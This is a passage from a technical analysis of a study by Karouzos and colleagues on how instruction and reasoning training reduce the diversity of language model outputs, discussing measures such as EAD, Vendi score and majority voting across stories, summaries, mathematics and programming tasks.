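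The likely explanation is that the base model repeats itself within individual outputs. Ordinary prose seldom repeats a sequence of four or five words, so an EAD of 0.23 is very low for a measure that includes such sequences. The base model's stories also differ a lot from one another, so most of the repetition is probably within individual stories. Base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures, and assistants do so less often. Training would then reduce repetition within outputs but increase it across them.

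In pooled text, a drop in repetition within outputs can offset a loss of variety between them. Suppose a base model answers a prompt once with "rain rain rain rain" and once with "snow snow snow snow", and the trained model answers "rain fell all night" both times. The number of types in the pooled text doubles from two to four, even though the trained model's two answers are identical. Dividing the entropy into a part within outputs and a part between them would show the loss, because the part between outputs drops from ln 2 to 0.

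The settings are consistent with this explanation. When Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, with a stricter top-p limit, its EAD for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36. In the OLMo 2 experiment, where EAD fell during training, Khoriaty and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0 and cut the responses short, which left less room for loops. But temperature does not explain the loss of diversity between outputs. The low setting reduced the base model's average embedding distance by 11%, so running the base model at 1.0 would have widened the gap.

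Output length could also distort EAD, despite its adjustment. The 16 stories for a prompt total about 11,300 running words, averaged over all the models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely types, about 10,700 of those words would be different, so the adjustment changes the result by only 6%. Real words are far from equally likely, so a longer text repeats many more of them than this calculation allows for.

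A word-level Gini coefficient (G) would probably have been misleading in the same direction as EAD, because among texts of equal length, those with more distinct words tend to have a lower G on plain counts. Confirming this would require calculating G on the actual outputs, since EAD ignores how often each sequence occurs.

Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, the effective number of different outputs in a set. It resembles the effective number of types, but it counts outputs instead of words and allows two outputs to be partly similar. Two identical outputs score 1, two unrelated outputs score 2, and two outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. For the 16 stories, the average score falls from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both final models. On GSM8K the Think model scores 1.3, so asking it 16 times yields little more variety than asking once. The Vendi score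 uses the same embeddings as the distances, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

A third measure is based on whether outputs support or contradict each other, and it exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, which collects questions about contested values, the base model scores 1.09, the final Think model 1.04, and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers have become similar in topic and phrasing but still contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects a real range of opinions or just inconsistency.

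### Whether the reasoning format is responsible

Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning might make their answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once. They reported that diversity did not recover on any task and concluded that the collapse is in the model's weights.

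Their own results for summaries contradict the first part of that conclusion. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rises from 0.161 to 0.323 on TL;DR, close to the base model's 0.353. It rises from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. On the other 12 tasks it changes by less than 0.06, and on four of them it falls.

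The more varied summaries were also worse. A judge model chose Think's CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries over the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore be different mistakes. The test supports the conclusion about weights for most tasks, but it does not show how much the format contributes for summaries.

### Diversity among good answers

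A base model's outputs may vary because many of them are wrong. If training removes only the wrong ones, diversity falls without loss to the user. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance again using only the correct outputs. The last column of the table gives the drop in distance among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs, for the final Instruct model.

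| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
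| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares, perhaps because they averaged over more models. Their shares are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. They report 38% for MBPP, but the share calculated from their table is 62%.

On most of these tasks, the correct answers themselves became more alike. On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety seems to have been among incorrect answers, but that result is based on very few problems. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its diversity among correct outputs could be measured on at most 23 of them. These are presumably the easiest, and easy problems have fewer different solutions.

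Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This finding and less favourable ones about alignment training can both be correct, because they depend on what counts as diversity. Suppose that, in 16 attempts, a base model gives two completely different good answers and a trained model gives 15 good answers of four kinds. The base model's good answers differ more from each other on average, but the trained model gives the user more kinds of good answer.

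On GSM8K, however, the base model is ahead by both standards. About half of its 16 answers are correct, and these have an effective number of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the Think model's 15 correct answers. The favourable conclusion is more plausible where a base model rarely succeeds, as in programming.

Voting can test diversity without word counts or embeddings. The model answers each problem 16 times, and its most frequent answer counts as final. This can correct occasional mistakes, but only if the attempts differ. On GSM8K, voting raises accuracy from 56% to 80% for the base model, but only from 93.0% to 93.4% for Think. Think has less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On the algebra problems, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero mathematics model both solve about 49% on the first attempt. Voting adds 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for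 RL-Zero, whose correct answers are about twice as diverse.

Stories have no correct answer to vote on, so no such test exists for them. The judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so training clearly improved them by that standard. But the judge compared one story from each model at a time, so its preferences could not reflect that the same model had written a very similar story in its other 15 attempts.
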